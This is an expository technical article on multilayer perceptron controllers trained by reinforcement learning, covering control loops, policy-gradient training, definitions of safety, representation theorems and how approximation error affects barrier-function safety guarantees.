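# Multilayer perceptron controllers trained by reinforcement learning: what they can represent and where they fail in safety-critical control

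## How a neural network acts as a controller and how reward trains it

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a basic neural network made of layers of simple units, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. It maps a fixed-length list of numbers to another fixed-length list and keeps no memory of earlier inputs. An MLP can serve as a controller, the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Reinforcement learning is one way to set its weights. The network controls the machine or, far more often, a simulation of it, while a reward function scores the result at each moment and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored well. Researchers have used this method to balance poles, fly quadrotors and make four-legged robots walk.

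Control is safety-critical when a bad command can injure someone or wreck the machine. Reinforcement learning is awkward here because it maximises average reward, while people near the machine care about the worst case.

Control engineers design a controller that acts on a plant (the physical system) to minimise a cost. Reinforcement learning researchers call the controller a policy and the plant an environment, and they maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) aims to give the two fields a common vocabulary and treats the controller and the policy as one object, a function from the measured state to a command.

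### The control loop

A digital controller repeats one short cycle. Sensors measure the state of the plant, the controller computes a command, the motors apply the command and hold it until the next one arrives, and then the sensors measure again. In symbols,

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the command, $\pi$ the policy, $f$ the physics and $w_k$ the disturbances, such as gusts of wind.

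The plant and the policy form a closed loop. Each command changes the state from which the policy computes the next one, so errors can compound. A slightly wrong command moves the plant to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the network may err again, and after a few hundred steps the plant can be in a state that nobody planned for. Image classification differs in this respect, because mislabeling one photograph does not affect which photograph the classifier receives next.

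An MLP is attractive as a controller partly because it needs a fixed number of multiplications and additions per cycle, whatever the state. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) ran their controllers at 50 and 100 cycles a second, which leaves 20 or 10 milliseconds for each cycle. On a 128 MHz microcontroller, forty small MLPs each took 10 to 259 microseconds per evaluation, less than 2.6% of the cycle, and fitted into 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory.

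The standard toy example is the cart-pole. A cart slides along a short track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, an open-source benchmark suite, note that both fields have used it since the mid-1980s. The state is four numbers: the cart's position $x$ and velocity $\dot x$, the pole's angle $\theta$ from the vertical and its angular velocity $\dot\theta$. The command is one number, the force $F$ on the cart. Without friction, the pole's angular acceleration is

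$$\ddot\theta = \frac{M g\sin\theta - \left(F + m_p l\sin\theta\,\dot\theta^2\right)\cos\theta}{\left(\tfrac{4}{3}M - m_p\cos^2\theta\right) l},$$

with $M$ the mass of cart and pole together, $m_p$ the mass of the pole alone and $l$ half the pole's length. The term $Mg\sin\theta$ grows with the lean, so the further the pole tips, the harder gravity pulls it over, and doing nothing fails. The force enters with a minus sign: pushing the cart towards the side of the lean rotates the pole back up. But $\cos\theta$ multiplies the force, so the push loses its grip as the lean grows. With a motor of limited strength there are leans from which no permitted command catches the pole before it falls.

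Cao and colleagues require the cart to stay within 0.35 metres of the centre, the pole within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of the vertical, and the force under 10 newtons. They also limit both velocities. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the cart-pole from the suite by Yuan and colleagues and limits the cart to 0.2 metres either side of the centre.

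### The network as a function

An MLP alternates two operations. An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. A fixed nonlinear function, the activation, then bends each of the resulting numbers separately. With two hidden layers the controller is

$$h_1 = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad u = u_{\max}\tanh(W_3 h_2 + b_3).$$

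The activation $\sigma$ is usually either the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, or the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh z$, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Without activations, a network with any number of layers would reduce to a single affine map, because composing affine maps gives another affine map. Separate theorems address which control laws the full network can represent.

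Training adjusts the entries of the matrices and the bias vectors. For the cart-pole, with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output, the count is

$$\underbrace{(4\times 64+64)}_{320}+\underbrace{(64\times 64+64)}_{4{,}160}+\underbrace{(64\times 1+1)}_{65}=4{,}545.$$

That is an ordinary size. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used two hidden layers of 64 tanh units for simulated robots. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used two layers of 256 ReLU units, which would require more than 67,000 parameters for the cart-pole. Cao and colleagues went down to two units per layer, which requires only 19 parameters with the same inputs and output.

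The last $\tanh$ limits the output to the actuator's range. With $u_{\max}$ at 10 newtons, no setting of the weights can command a push of more than 10 newtons. This guarantee is very easy to obtain, but it covers only the command. The cart's position also depends on the plant, and a network can run the cart off the end of the track with pushes that are all within the limit.

An MLP has no memory, so its current input must contain everything that matters for the next command. For the cart-pole, a single camera frame or position reading is not enough, because the same lean calls for a different push depending on which way the pole is swinging. A common solution is to include recent history in the input. When Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot whose motors responded with a delay, they gave the network the current and the past five observations and actions.

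Balancing a pole near the vertical does not require 4,545 numbers, and the usual alternatives are much smaller or much more explicit. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller takes one error signal, the gap between where the plant is and where it should be, and adds up three weighted terms: the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. It has three numbers to tune and needs no model of the plant. Linear-quadratic control assumes linear physics and a penalty that grows with the square of deviation and effort. The best policy is then a fixed matrix times the state, which takes four numbers for the cart-pole. On a nonlinear plant, as Yuan and colleagues explain, the method uses a local linear approximation, so the policy is reliable only near the point where the approximation was made. Model predictive control (MPC) computes its commands as it runs instead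 of storing a finished policy. At every step it uses a model to find the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, subject to the limits on state and command, then applies the first command and starts again from the next measurement. State limits enter the calculation directly, which is a strong reason to prefer MPC where safety matters. However, MPC must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and its guarantee is no better than its model. Robust versions assume a known bound on the model's error and tighten the limits to allow for it, which Brunke and colleagues note usually makes the controller perform poorly.

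An MLP can often be used together with these alternatives. On the four-legged robot, the network output a target position for each leg, and a proportional-derivative controller (PID without the accumulated error term) drove the motors to reach it. In some of their experiments, Cao and colleagues add the MLP's output to that of a fixed linear controller, so that the network learns a correction. The case for the MLP is strongest where nobody has a good model, or where the control cycle is too short to solve an optimisation problem.

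### What the reward asks for

Reinforcement learning models the control problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for each possible next state, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Control engineers write the state and action as $x$ and $u$. The policy $\pi_\phi(a\mid s)$ is the MLP, with $\phi$ standing for all its weights and biases. During training the policy is usually random, meaning that the network outputs the centre of a bell curve and the algorithm draws the action from that curve.

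The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and training looks for the weights that maximise the expected return,

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The expectation averages over starting states, disturbances and the policy's random draws. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Haarnoja and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. At 50 cycles a second, 100 steps take two seconds, and a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

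For the cart-pole, Yuan and colleagues implement the traditional reward of 1 for every step on which the pole is upright, and they end the run when the pole passes a threshold angle or time runs out. Without discounting, the return is the number of steps the pole stayed upright. They also offer a reward equal to minus the quadratic cost used in linear-quadratic control, so that engineers can compare that method with reinforcement learning on one scale. The upright reward has no term for the end of the track, so a designer who wants to keep the cart on the track has to add one or end the run when the cart gets there.

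### Following the gradient of the reward

How does an algorithm improve 4,545 numbers when all it gets is a score? The policy gradient answers this by trial and comparison. Run the policy, note after each action whether things went better or worse than expected, and change the weights so that the actions that turned out well become more probable and the others less so. Schulman and colleagues give the usual estimate as

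$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\right].$$

The first factor is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more probable. The second factor, the advantage $\hat A_t$, estimates how much better that action did than the policy's average from the same state. Computing it requires a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the return from each state. The advantage is the reward recorded after the action, plus the critic's prediction for the last recorded state, minus its prediction for the state in which the action was taken. Suppose the policy's bell curve in some state is centred on 3 newtons, the sampled force is 4, and the pole then stays up longer than the critic predicted. The advantage is positive, so the update moves the centre from 3 towards 4 in that state, and also towards 4 in similar states because they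 share the same weights.

The formula does not include the physics $f$, so the method needs no model of the plant, only experience of controlling it. This is why it can be applied to plants that other methods cannot handle. The experience must include mistakes, because the algorithm identifies better forces by comparing them with worse ones the policy has tried. Brunke and colleagues describe this as a long-standing obstacle to safety during learning, since exploring means taking actions that may be unsafe.

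The plain policy gradient is wasteful, because each batch of experience properly supports a single update: the formula holds for data that the current policy collected, and after one update the policy is a different one. Squeezing many updates out of one batch can change the policy ruinously. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the remedy that Schulman and colleagues proposed, tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the probability of an action under the new policy and under the one that collected the data, and maximises

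$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once a successful action is 20% more likely than before, while the minimum keeps the full penalty for changes that lower the objective. The algorithm can then train on the same batch several times. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with three training runs of a million steps on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts PPO among the most popular algorithms that learn only from the current policy's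 data. The word "proximal" can mislead a newcomer to safety, because it refers to keeping the new policy close to the old one, and clipping does not limit where the cart goes.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, reduces this waste in another way. It stores every step in a replay pool and keeps learning from all of them, including those collected under older policies. This works because its critic learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for state and action together, which is the expected return after taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy from then on. The policy network then shifts towards actions with a high $Q$. Critics tend to overestimate, and a policy trained to favour actions with high values will exploit those errors, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. SAC is called "soft" because it adds a bonus $\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$ to the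 reward at each step, where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The bonus keeps the policy trying alternatives where several actions look about equally good. The algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to hold the average randomness near a set target, and a tanh keeps every randomly drawn action inside the actuator's range. In tests by Haarnoja and colleagues, which scored the policy on its average action instead of a random one, SAC roughly matched its rivals on easy simulated tasks and beat them, including PPO, on hard ones.

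Reward can also train a network without PPO or SAC. Cao and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to the weights in one copy of the network, subtracts the same noise in another, runs both copies, and moves the weights towards the copy that scored better. Their results are therefore evidence of what small MLPs can do as controllers, but weaker evidence of how the same networks would perform if trained with PPO or SAC.

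### Why the training happens in a simulator

Running a physical cart-pole for a million steps at 50 cycles a second takes five and a half hours, not counting the time spent resetting the pole after it falls. A single copy of the simulator by Yuan and colleagues collects data 10 to 20 times faster than real time, so the same million steps take between 17 and 33 minutes. Simulation also avoids damaging hardware early in training, when the policy is close to random and crashes constantly.

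A controller can be trained on the real machine, without simulation. The four-legged robot of Haarnoja and colleagues learned to walk in 160,000 steps, or about 400 attempts over about two hours. It practised only on flat ground but could then cope with a slope, wooden blocks and stairs. People had to reset it when it fell or wandered off, and the researchers added penalties for the two most common kinds of failure. They also note that too many falls would eventually damage the robot. Training this way would be much riskier with a loaded lorry or a reactor than with a small robot.

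The price of the simulator is that it is wrong somewhere. The real pole is a little heavier, or the real motor a little slower. The usual remedy is domain randomisation: draw the physical parameters afresh for each training run and maximise the return averaged over the draws,

$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\phi;\xi)\right],$$

where $\xi$ might hold the two masses and the length of the pole. The suite by Yuan and colleagues can randomise all three, along with the starting state, and can add noise to commands and measurements and shove the plant from outside. Cao and colleagues rely on noise of this kind, 5% on the sensors and 1% on the actuators at every step.

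A memoryless MLP cannot infer from earlier steps which pole it is controlling, so it must learn one control law that works tolerably across the whole range. This can reduce performance on any particular plant. The objective is still an average, so a difficult combination of heavy pole and slow motor contributes to it only in proportion to how often it occurs. The distribution $p(\xi)$ is also a guess, and no sample from it includes an effect that the simulator omits. Cao and colleagues complain that researchers often check the resulting robustness on a limited set of scenarios, which by itself is not evidence that a policy is ready to deploy.

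### Three things "safe" can mean

If the cart must stay within 0.35 metres of the centre, it is safe when $c \le 0$, where $c = |x| - 0.35$. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of demand that an engineer can place on such a $c$.

A hard constraint requires $c_k \le 0$ at every step $k$ of every run, under every disturbance that the engineer has agreed to consider.

A limit on the probability of violation requires $\Pr(c_k \le 0) \ge p$ for some chosen $p$ below 1. Brunke and colleagues apply the limit to each time step. A one-minute run at 50 cycles a second has 3,000 steps, so a limit of 99.9% per step permits three violated steps per run on average. Cao and colleagues instead consider whole runs, and show that the probability of a run breaking a constraint or falling short of a promised performance is at most $\varepsilon$ when starting states and disturbances are drawn from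 a stated distribution. They establish this bound by sampling, so it holds with confidence $1-\delta$, which allows for the chance that the sample makes the policy look better than it is.

A cost budget requires only that the expected total penalty for violations not exceed a threshold $d$, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k c_k\right] \le d$, where $c_k$ now stands for the non-negative penalty at step $k$. An MDP with such a budget is called a constrained MDP.

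Now take a trained policy, run it 1,000 times from random starts, and let it crash once.

If the requirement was a hard constraint, one crash in 1,000 runs is enough to show that the policy has failed.

One crash in 1,000 independent runs puts the true crash rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. That is good evidence that the policy meets a requirement of at most one crash in 100 runs. It doesn't show that the policy meets a requirement of at most one in 1,000, because a policy with four times that crash rate could have produced the same result. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests quadrotor policies from 1,000 starting states under three position limits and reports 100% "sampled-episode safety", a term that rightly limits the claim to the episodes tested. Even with no crashes in 1,000 independent runs, the true crash rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and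 any stronger claim requires a proof.

If the demand was a cost budget, the answer depends on what the cost counts. If each crash costs 1, the average cost is 0.001 per run, and a budget of 0.01 would have allowed nine more crashes. The expected cost then equals the crash probability, so the budget is a limit on that probability. This no longer holds if the cost is 1 for every step the cart spends beyond its limit. With a budget of 1 per run, a policy that strays for a single step in each of the 1,000 runs uses exactly its budget. So does a policy with 999 clean runs and one run that spends 1,000 steps out of bounds, although the first policy's violation rate is 100% and the second's is 0.1%.

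Brunke and colleagues find that research on safe reinforcement learning frequently uses constrained MDPs, often with a multiplier that weights the penalty for unsafe behavior during training. A policy trained this way can crash occasionally and still satisfy every constraint its designers specified.

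## Proofs about which control laws a network can represent

Training cannot produce a safe controller if no setting of the network's weights is safe. A proof can determine whether safe weights exist because it can cover every possible setting at once, which simulation cannot do. Some network can closely approximate any given continuous control law, but it may have to be enormous, and a close approximation of a safe controller can still be unsafe.

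### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known result is the universal approximation theorem, whose first versions date from the late 1980s. Let $K$ be a compact set of states, meaning a set that is bounded and contains its own boundary, such as all cart-pole states up to and including some stated limits. Let $\pi^*$ be any continuous function that assigns a command to each state in $K$. Then for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there is an MLP $N$ with one hidden layer such that

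$$\max_{x\in K}\ \lVert N(x)-\pi^*(x)\rVert<\varepsilon .$$

The error bound is uniform, meaning it holds at every state in $K$, not just on average. ReLU and tanh activations both qualify. A ReLU network with a single input can approximate the target by joining points on the target's graph with straight lines, using one hidden unit to change the slope at each point. Placing the points closer together reduces the error.

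The theorem covers only continuous control laws, and some safety tasks have no continuous safe policy. Even for a continuous control law, the theorem leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know.

This result does not give the network size required. With ten marks per axis, a grid over the four cart-pole variables has 10,000 points, and a grid over the twelve variables that describe a quadrotor's motion has a trillion. General bounds on network size grow in a similar way. In *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) train networks to approximate a formula for safe commands and quote a bound on the number of parameters needed for an error of $\varepsilon$. With two commands and two constraints, the bound grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so halving the error multiplies it by 16. With ten of each, it grows as $\varepsilon^{-100}$,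 and the multiplier is about $10^{30}$. Such bounds allow for the worst function in a broad class, and a particular control law can be far easier to approximate. The network that Mestres and colleagues trained for ten commands and ten constraints had six layers of at most 256 units, with a few hundred thousand parameters, and it worked in simulation.

The theorem also does not guarantee that gradient steps from a random start will reach good weights, even when such weights exist. Chen, Saulnier and colleagues (2018), in *Approximating Explicit Model Predictive Control Using Constrained Neural Networks*, train a ReLU network by policy gradient to control linear plants, but the convergence guarantee they cite covers only locally optimal solutions, which may be worse than the best the network could do. Reinforcement learning also provides only scores, not $\pi^*$, so nobody can directly measure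 how far the network is from the best policy.

The theorem does not limit the network's error outside $K$. Suppose $K$ is the interval from −1 to 1 and a network matches the target there. Adding $100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ to its output leaves its commands on $K$ unchanged but raises its command at $x=2$ by 100. The theorem applies equally well to both networks, and any test that samples only from $K$ gives the same results for both.

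The network of Mestres and colleagues takes the coefficients of the safety constraints as input and must work whenever some command strictly satisfies every constraint. The set of such coefficients does not contain its boundary, so it is not compact, and the theorem covers only compact subsets of it. These subsets leave out cases where the constraints nearly contradict each other, which are the hardest cases for safety.

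### Why a ReLU network is a patchwork of linear controllers

Take a controller with two hidden layers of ReLU units and, for now, no tanh on the output. At any given state each unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then

$$u = W_3 D_2\big(W_2 D_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3 .$$

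As long as no unit switches, $D_1$ and $D_2$ stay the same, and the whole expression is a fixed matrix times $x$ plus a fixed vector. The controller is therefore affine within each region of states that share an on-off pattern. These regions have flat sides, and the controller's output doesn't jump at the boundaries between them. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out the connection to gain scheduling, in which engineers design linear controllers by hand and switch between them according to operating conditions. A tanh on the output makes each piece slightly curved, while clipping the output at the actuator's limits keeps the function piecewise affine.

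The simplest useful example is a proportional controller with a limited actuator. Its command is $kx$ cut off at −1 and 1, and two ReLU units reproduce it exactly:

$$\mathrm{clip}(kx,-1,1) = -1+\mathrm{ReLU}(kx+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(kx-1).$$

When $kx$ is below −1, both units are off and the result is −1. When $kx is between −1 and 1, only the first unit is on, and the result is $-1+kx+1=kx$. When $kx$ is above 1, both units are on, the two copies of $kx$ cancel, and the result is 1. The approximation error is zero everywhere, even outside a compact set.

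With one input and one hidden layer, $d$ units give at most $d+1$ pieces, because each unit can change the slope only once. Depth can do much better. The function

$$T(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right)$$

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Feeding its output into another copy of itself gives two such peaks, a third copy gives four, and ten copies give a zigzag with $2^{10}=1{,}024$ pieces. Those ten layers use 20 units, whereas a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023.

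### Exact copies of a predictive controller

Model predictive control also gives a piecewise affine control law, at least for linear plants with linear constraints and a quadratic cost. For example, for the plant $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$ with $|u_k|\le1$, a controller that looks one step ahead might minimise $p\,x_{k+1}^2+r\,u_k^2$. Without the limit on $u_k$, the best command is $-\frac{p}{p+r}x_k$. The cost is a parabola in $u_k$, so with the limit the best command is the permitted value nearest to this one, which gives the clipped proportional controller with a minus sign in front.

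In a larger problem, the optimal plan touches only some of the constraints. For each combination of constraints it touches, the optimality conditions are linear equations whose solution is an affine function of the state. With $q$ constraints there are at most $2^q$ combinations, although Chen and colleagues note that usually far fewer occur. In explicit MPC, an engineer computes and stores these affine functions and the regions where they apply in advance, so the controller can look up the right function at each step instead of solving an optimisation problem. This becomes impractical for large problems because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints.

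Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, prove that a ReLU network can represent such a law exactly. They first write each command as a difference of two convex piecewise affine functions, $\gamma(x)-\eta(x)$. For the clipped controller these are $\gamma=\max(-1,kx)$ and $\eta=\max(0,kx-1)$. A convex piecewise affine function is the maximum of its affine pieces, and a ReLU can take a maximum because

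$$\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

A deep network can therefore process the pieces one layer at a time. In each layer, one unit updates the running maximum and the others pass the state along. For a plant with $n_x$ state variables, this takes $n_x+1$ units per layer and one layer for each piece of the convex function. A plant with $n_u$ commands needs $2n_u$ such networks, whose outputs the controller subtracts in pairs. In Karg and Lucia's worked example, the MPC law for an oscillator with two state variables has five regions and splits into two convex functions of three pieces each, so two networks, each with three layers of three units, are enough.

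*Exact representation and efficient approximations of linear model predictive control laws* (2024) proves the same kind of result for networks that use the clip function, called HardTanh, as their activation. These networks usually need far fewer layers and units than ReLU networks.

Every proof about the MPC law also holds for a network that equals it. In Karg and Lucia's set-up, these include proofs of stability and permanent constraint satisfaction, provided that the plant is exactly linear and undisturbed. Some settings of an MLP's weights therefore satisfy hard constraints as well as a predictive controller does, so MLPs as a class are not inherently unsafe.

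In practice, engineers rarely want an exact copy of the control law, because even Karg and Lucia's test problems have exact laws with many regions: 2,317 for two masses on springs and 1,638 for a pendulum on a cart. Karg and Lucia therefore trained small networks on examples of the correct command, using supervised rather than reinforcement learning, and compared them with the exact laws.

| Problem | Controller | Memory (kB) | Average settling time, exact law = 1 |
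|---|---|---:|---:|
| Masses on springs | Exact law | 691.9 | 1 |
| | 6 layers of 6 units | 1.93 | 1.015 |
| | 1 layer of 43 units | 2.02 | 1.125 |
| Pendulum on a cart | Exact law | 444.7 | 1 |
| | 6 layers of 10 units | 4.77 | 1.038 |
| | 1 layer of 120 units | 5.63 | 1.060 |

The deep network for the masses stored only 247 numbers and settled almost as fast as the exact law. A shallow network of similar size did noticeably worse, as one would expect if extra pieces help. The deep networks lost more in safety than in speed. In tests from 10,000 random starts, the deep network for the masses kept every constraint from 97.7% as many starts as the exact law did. For the pendulum, the figure was 95.1%, although the network was less than 4% slower.

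Karg and Lucia recovered some assurance by excluding part of the state space. For the pendulum, they fitted an ellipsoid that excluded every failed start and covered 53.3% of the starts that the exact law handles. No new test run from inside the ellipsoid violated a constraint, which supports a claim, with more than 99.9% confidence, that at least 97.0% of such runs are safe. This bound on the probability of violation is much weaker than the hard guarantee of the exact law that the network imitates.

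### A simple plant whose best policy is complicated

One might hope that a simple plant always has a simple best policy. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove otherwise with a plant whose state is a single number $s$ between 0 and 1. There are two actions:

$$f(s,0)=2s \bmod 1,\qquad f(s,1)=2s+2^{-H} \bmod 1,$$

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The number $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. Each step earns a reward of 1 if $s\ge\frac12$, and action 1 costs a small charge of $2(\gamma^{H-1}-\gamma^H)$. For either action, a graph of the next state against the present one has at most three straight pieces.

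The solution is clear in binary. Doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that crossed the point. The reward depends only on the first remaining digit. If $H=4$, then $\gamma=0.75$ and action 1 adds $2^{-4}$, which changes the fourth digit of the next state. That digit was the fifth before the shift.

If the fifth digit is 0, action 1 turns it into a 1. That 1 reaches the front three steps later and earns a reward with a discounted value of $\gamma^4\approx0.32$, more than the charge of 0.21. If the digit is already 1, adding another 1 carries into the place to its left. At best this brings one reward forward by a step, which is worth 0.11, less than the charge. So the best policy takes action 1 exactly when the fifth digit is 0.

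The state 0.30 is $0.01001\ldots$ in binary, so its fifth digit is 1 and the best action is 0. The state 0.33 is $0.01010\ldots$, so its fifth digit is 0 and the best action is 1. The best action switches every $\frac{1}{32}$ of the interval, which gives 32 pieces, or $2^{H+1}$ in general. Looking $H$ steps ahead means applying the doubling function $H$ times, and each application doubles the number of pieces, as in the zigzag network.

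Dong and colleagues also prove that even if a piecewise linear policy only has to achieve 92% of the optimal return, the number of pieces it needs grows exponentially with $H$. Always taking action 0 requires only one piece and achieves about 73% of the optimal return when $H$ is large.

The corollary for neural networks rules out only networks of constant depth whose width grows at most polynomially with $H$. A network with one input and $L$ layers of $d$ units has at most $(d+1)^L$ pieces, which is a polynomial in $d$ if $L$ is fixed. If the depth may grow with $H$, the number of pieces can grow exponentially and the argument no longer applies. Dong and colleagues note that a model with $H$ layers could represent the solution by reproducing the calculation step by step, but they found such a model hard to train even on a toy problem.

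The bound does not apply to planning, because no network has to store the policy. Like MPC, a planner stores only the dynamics, which have few pieces. It can also look ahead $k$ steps and use a stored value function for the remaining steps. Dong and colleagues prove that the value function then needs only $2^{H-k+1}$ pieces, so each extra step of planning halves the number of pieces. Planning takes longer, however, because trying every sequence of $k$ actions means trying $2^k$ sequences. The choice between explicit and ordinary MPC involves the same trade-off between storage and computation time.

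The example is a weak guide to real machines. With $\gamma=0.99$ the effective horizon is 100, and the best action depends on the 101st binary digit of the state. No sensor measures that finely, and an ordinary double-precision number holds only 53 binary digits. A planner would fail too, since it needs the same digits. Still, the theorem shows that simple physics alone is no reason to expect a small network to suffice.

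To look for the effect in less contrived problems, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-dimensional plants with at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they designed the random plants to fluctuate more, 68.7% had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. On one plant whose best policy had 765 pieces, a standard algorithm that learns action values fell far short of the optimum even with 16,384 hidden units and a million training runs. They take this as a sign of insufficient expressive power. The exact value function had about 40,000 pieces, more than the network could represent. But 16,384 units are more than enough for a value function that ranks the two actions correctly, so training difficulties probably contributed.

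Experiments on realistic simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a robot hand turning a cube, revealed no case that a sufficiently large network could not represent. Given enough data, soft actor-critic matched the best known performance, and adding a planner to the converged policies did not improve them.

### How complicated trained policies are

Cohan and colleagues measured the complexity of trained policies directly. They used PPO to train ReLU policies with 18 different architectures, from 32 to 192 units in one to four layers, on four simulated walking and swimming tasks. They then counted how often each fully trained policy's path through the state space crossed from one linear region into another.

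Training increased the number of crossings along that path by only about 50%. The density of regions was roughly proportional to the number of units. Depth had a small additional effect, far short of the exponential growth it makes possible. Training also did not concentrate the regions where the policy spends its time, since the density along the trained path was similar to the density along paths made by random actions. Training with soft actor-critic gave similar results.

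These policies performed close to the best known results, so a modest number of affine pieces was enough for these tasks. Training apparently adjusted the existing pieces and added few new ones. However, most of the tasks involve repetitive gaits, and Cohan and colleagues warn that other tasks may behave differently. They also report average densities, but for safety, a single badly adjusted region that the machine seldom enters can matter more than the average.

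Another reason small networks may suffice is that a controlled machine visits only a small part of its state space. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove a version of this for the states that a policy can reach from a given start in a short time, over the course of its training. Under their assumptions, these states concentrate near a surface of dimension at most $2d_a+1$, where $d_a$ is the number of commands, however many state variables there are. For the cart-pole, which has one command and four state variables, the bound is 3. For a simulated cheetah with six joint torques, it is 13.

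The proof relies on strong assumptions. The network is infinitely wide, has one hidden layer, and is simplified so that its output is linear in the weights, and the plant has no randomness. In experiments with ordinary networks of one hidden layer, the estimated dimension stayed below the bound on all four simulated robots tested. Tiwari and colleagues also tried linear plants with one command and between 3 and 10 state variables. A suitable sequence of commands could drive these plants to any state, but the states reached by the network policies had an estimated dimension of at most 3.

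To perform well, a network therefore needs to be accurate only near the surface. That may not be enough for safety, because a gust or a stumble can push the machine off the surface, into states where training has provided little evidence about which commands are right.

### How a small error breaks a safety guarantee

Suppose a control law is provably safe and a network matches it to within $\sigma$ everywhere on a compact set. Whether the network is also safe depends on how much control error the safety proof tolerates.

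Many safety proofs use a barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive or zero at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. For a plant $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, a safe controller satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha h(x)\ \ge\ 0$$

at every safe state, with $\alpha>0$. The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. At the edge of the safe set $h=0$, so the inequality forbids $h$ to fall any further and the plant cannot leave. Stability proofs have the same form, with a function $V$ that measures the distance from the target and must always decrease.

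If the network's command is off by at most $\sigma$, the left-hand side can drop below zero by at most $G\sigma$, where $G$ is the largest effect a unit of command has on $h$. The barrier function can then fall to $-G\sigma/\alpha$ but no lower, provided these bounds also hold slightly outside the safe set. The plant therefore stays inside a set somewhat larger than the safe set.

For example, suppose a cart obeys $\dot x=u$ and there is a wall at $x=1$. The control law $u=1-x$ is safe because it slows the cart down so that it never passes the wall. If the network's command is always 0.1 too high, the cart obeys $\dot x=1.1-x$ and heads for $x=1.1$, which is 0.1 beyond the wall, so it hits the wall.

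Mestres and colleagues state the general result for barrier functions that tolerate command errors in this way, and conclude that a network which approximates a safe and stabilising controller makes the plant "close to safe and stable". This is not enough for a hard constraint, which allows no violations. One remedy is to add a margin, for example by training the network to respect a wall at 0.9. The margin must be at least $G\sigma/\alpha$, so choosing it requires a bound on $\sigma$ at every state, but training measures the error only at sampled states.

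In their simulations, a plain network steered a point around three obstacles from every starting position they tried, but the point came to rest near the target instead of on it. In a version with ten dimensions and nine obstacles, the network also avoided every collision, although the distance measure $V$ sometimes rose slightly near the target. They then added a final step that moves each command to a permitted one. This restored both guarantees, but the controller was no longer smooth. In the three-obstacle problem, the addition raised the computing time from about 0.05 to 0.2 milliseconds, while solving an optimisation problem at every step took 1.7 milliseconds.

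### What a controller without memory cannot do

All these theorems assume that the best command depends only on the current input. That assumption fails when something the sensors do not measure affects the plant.

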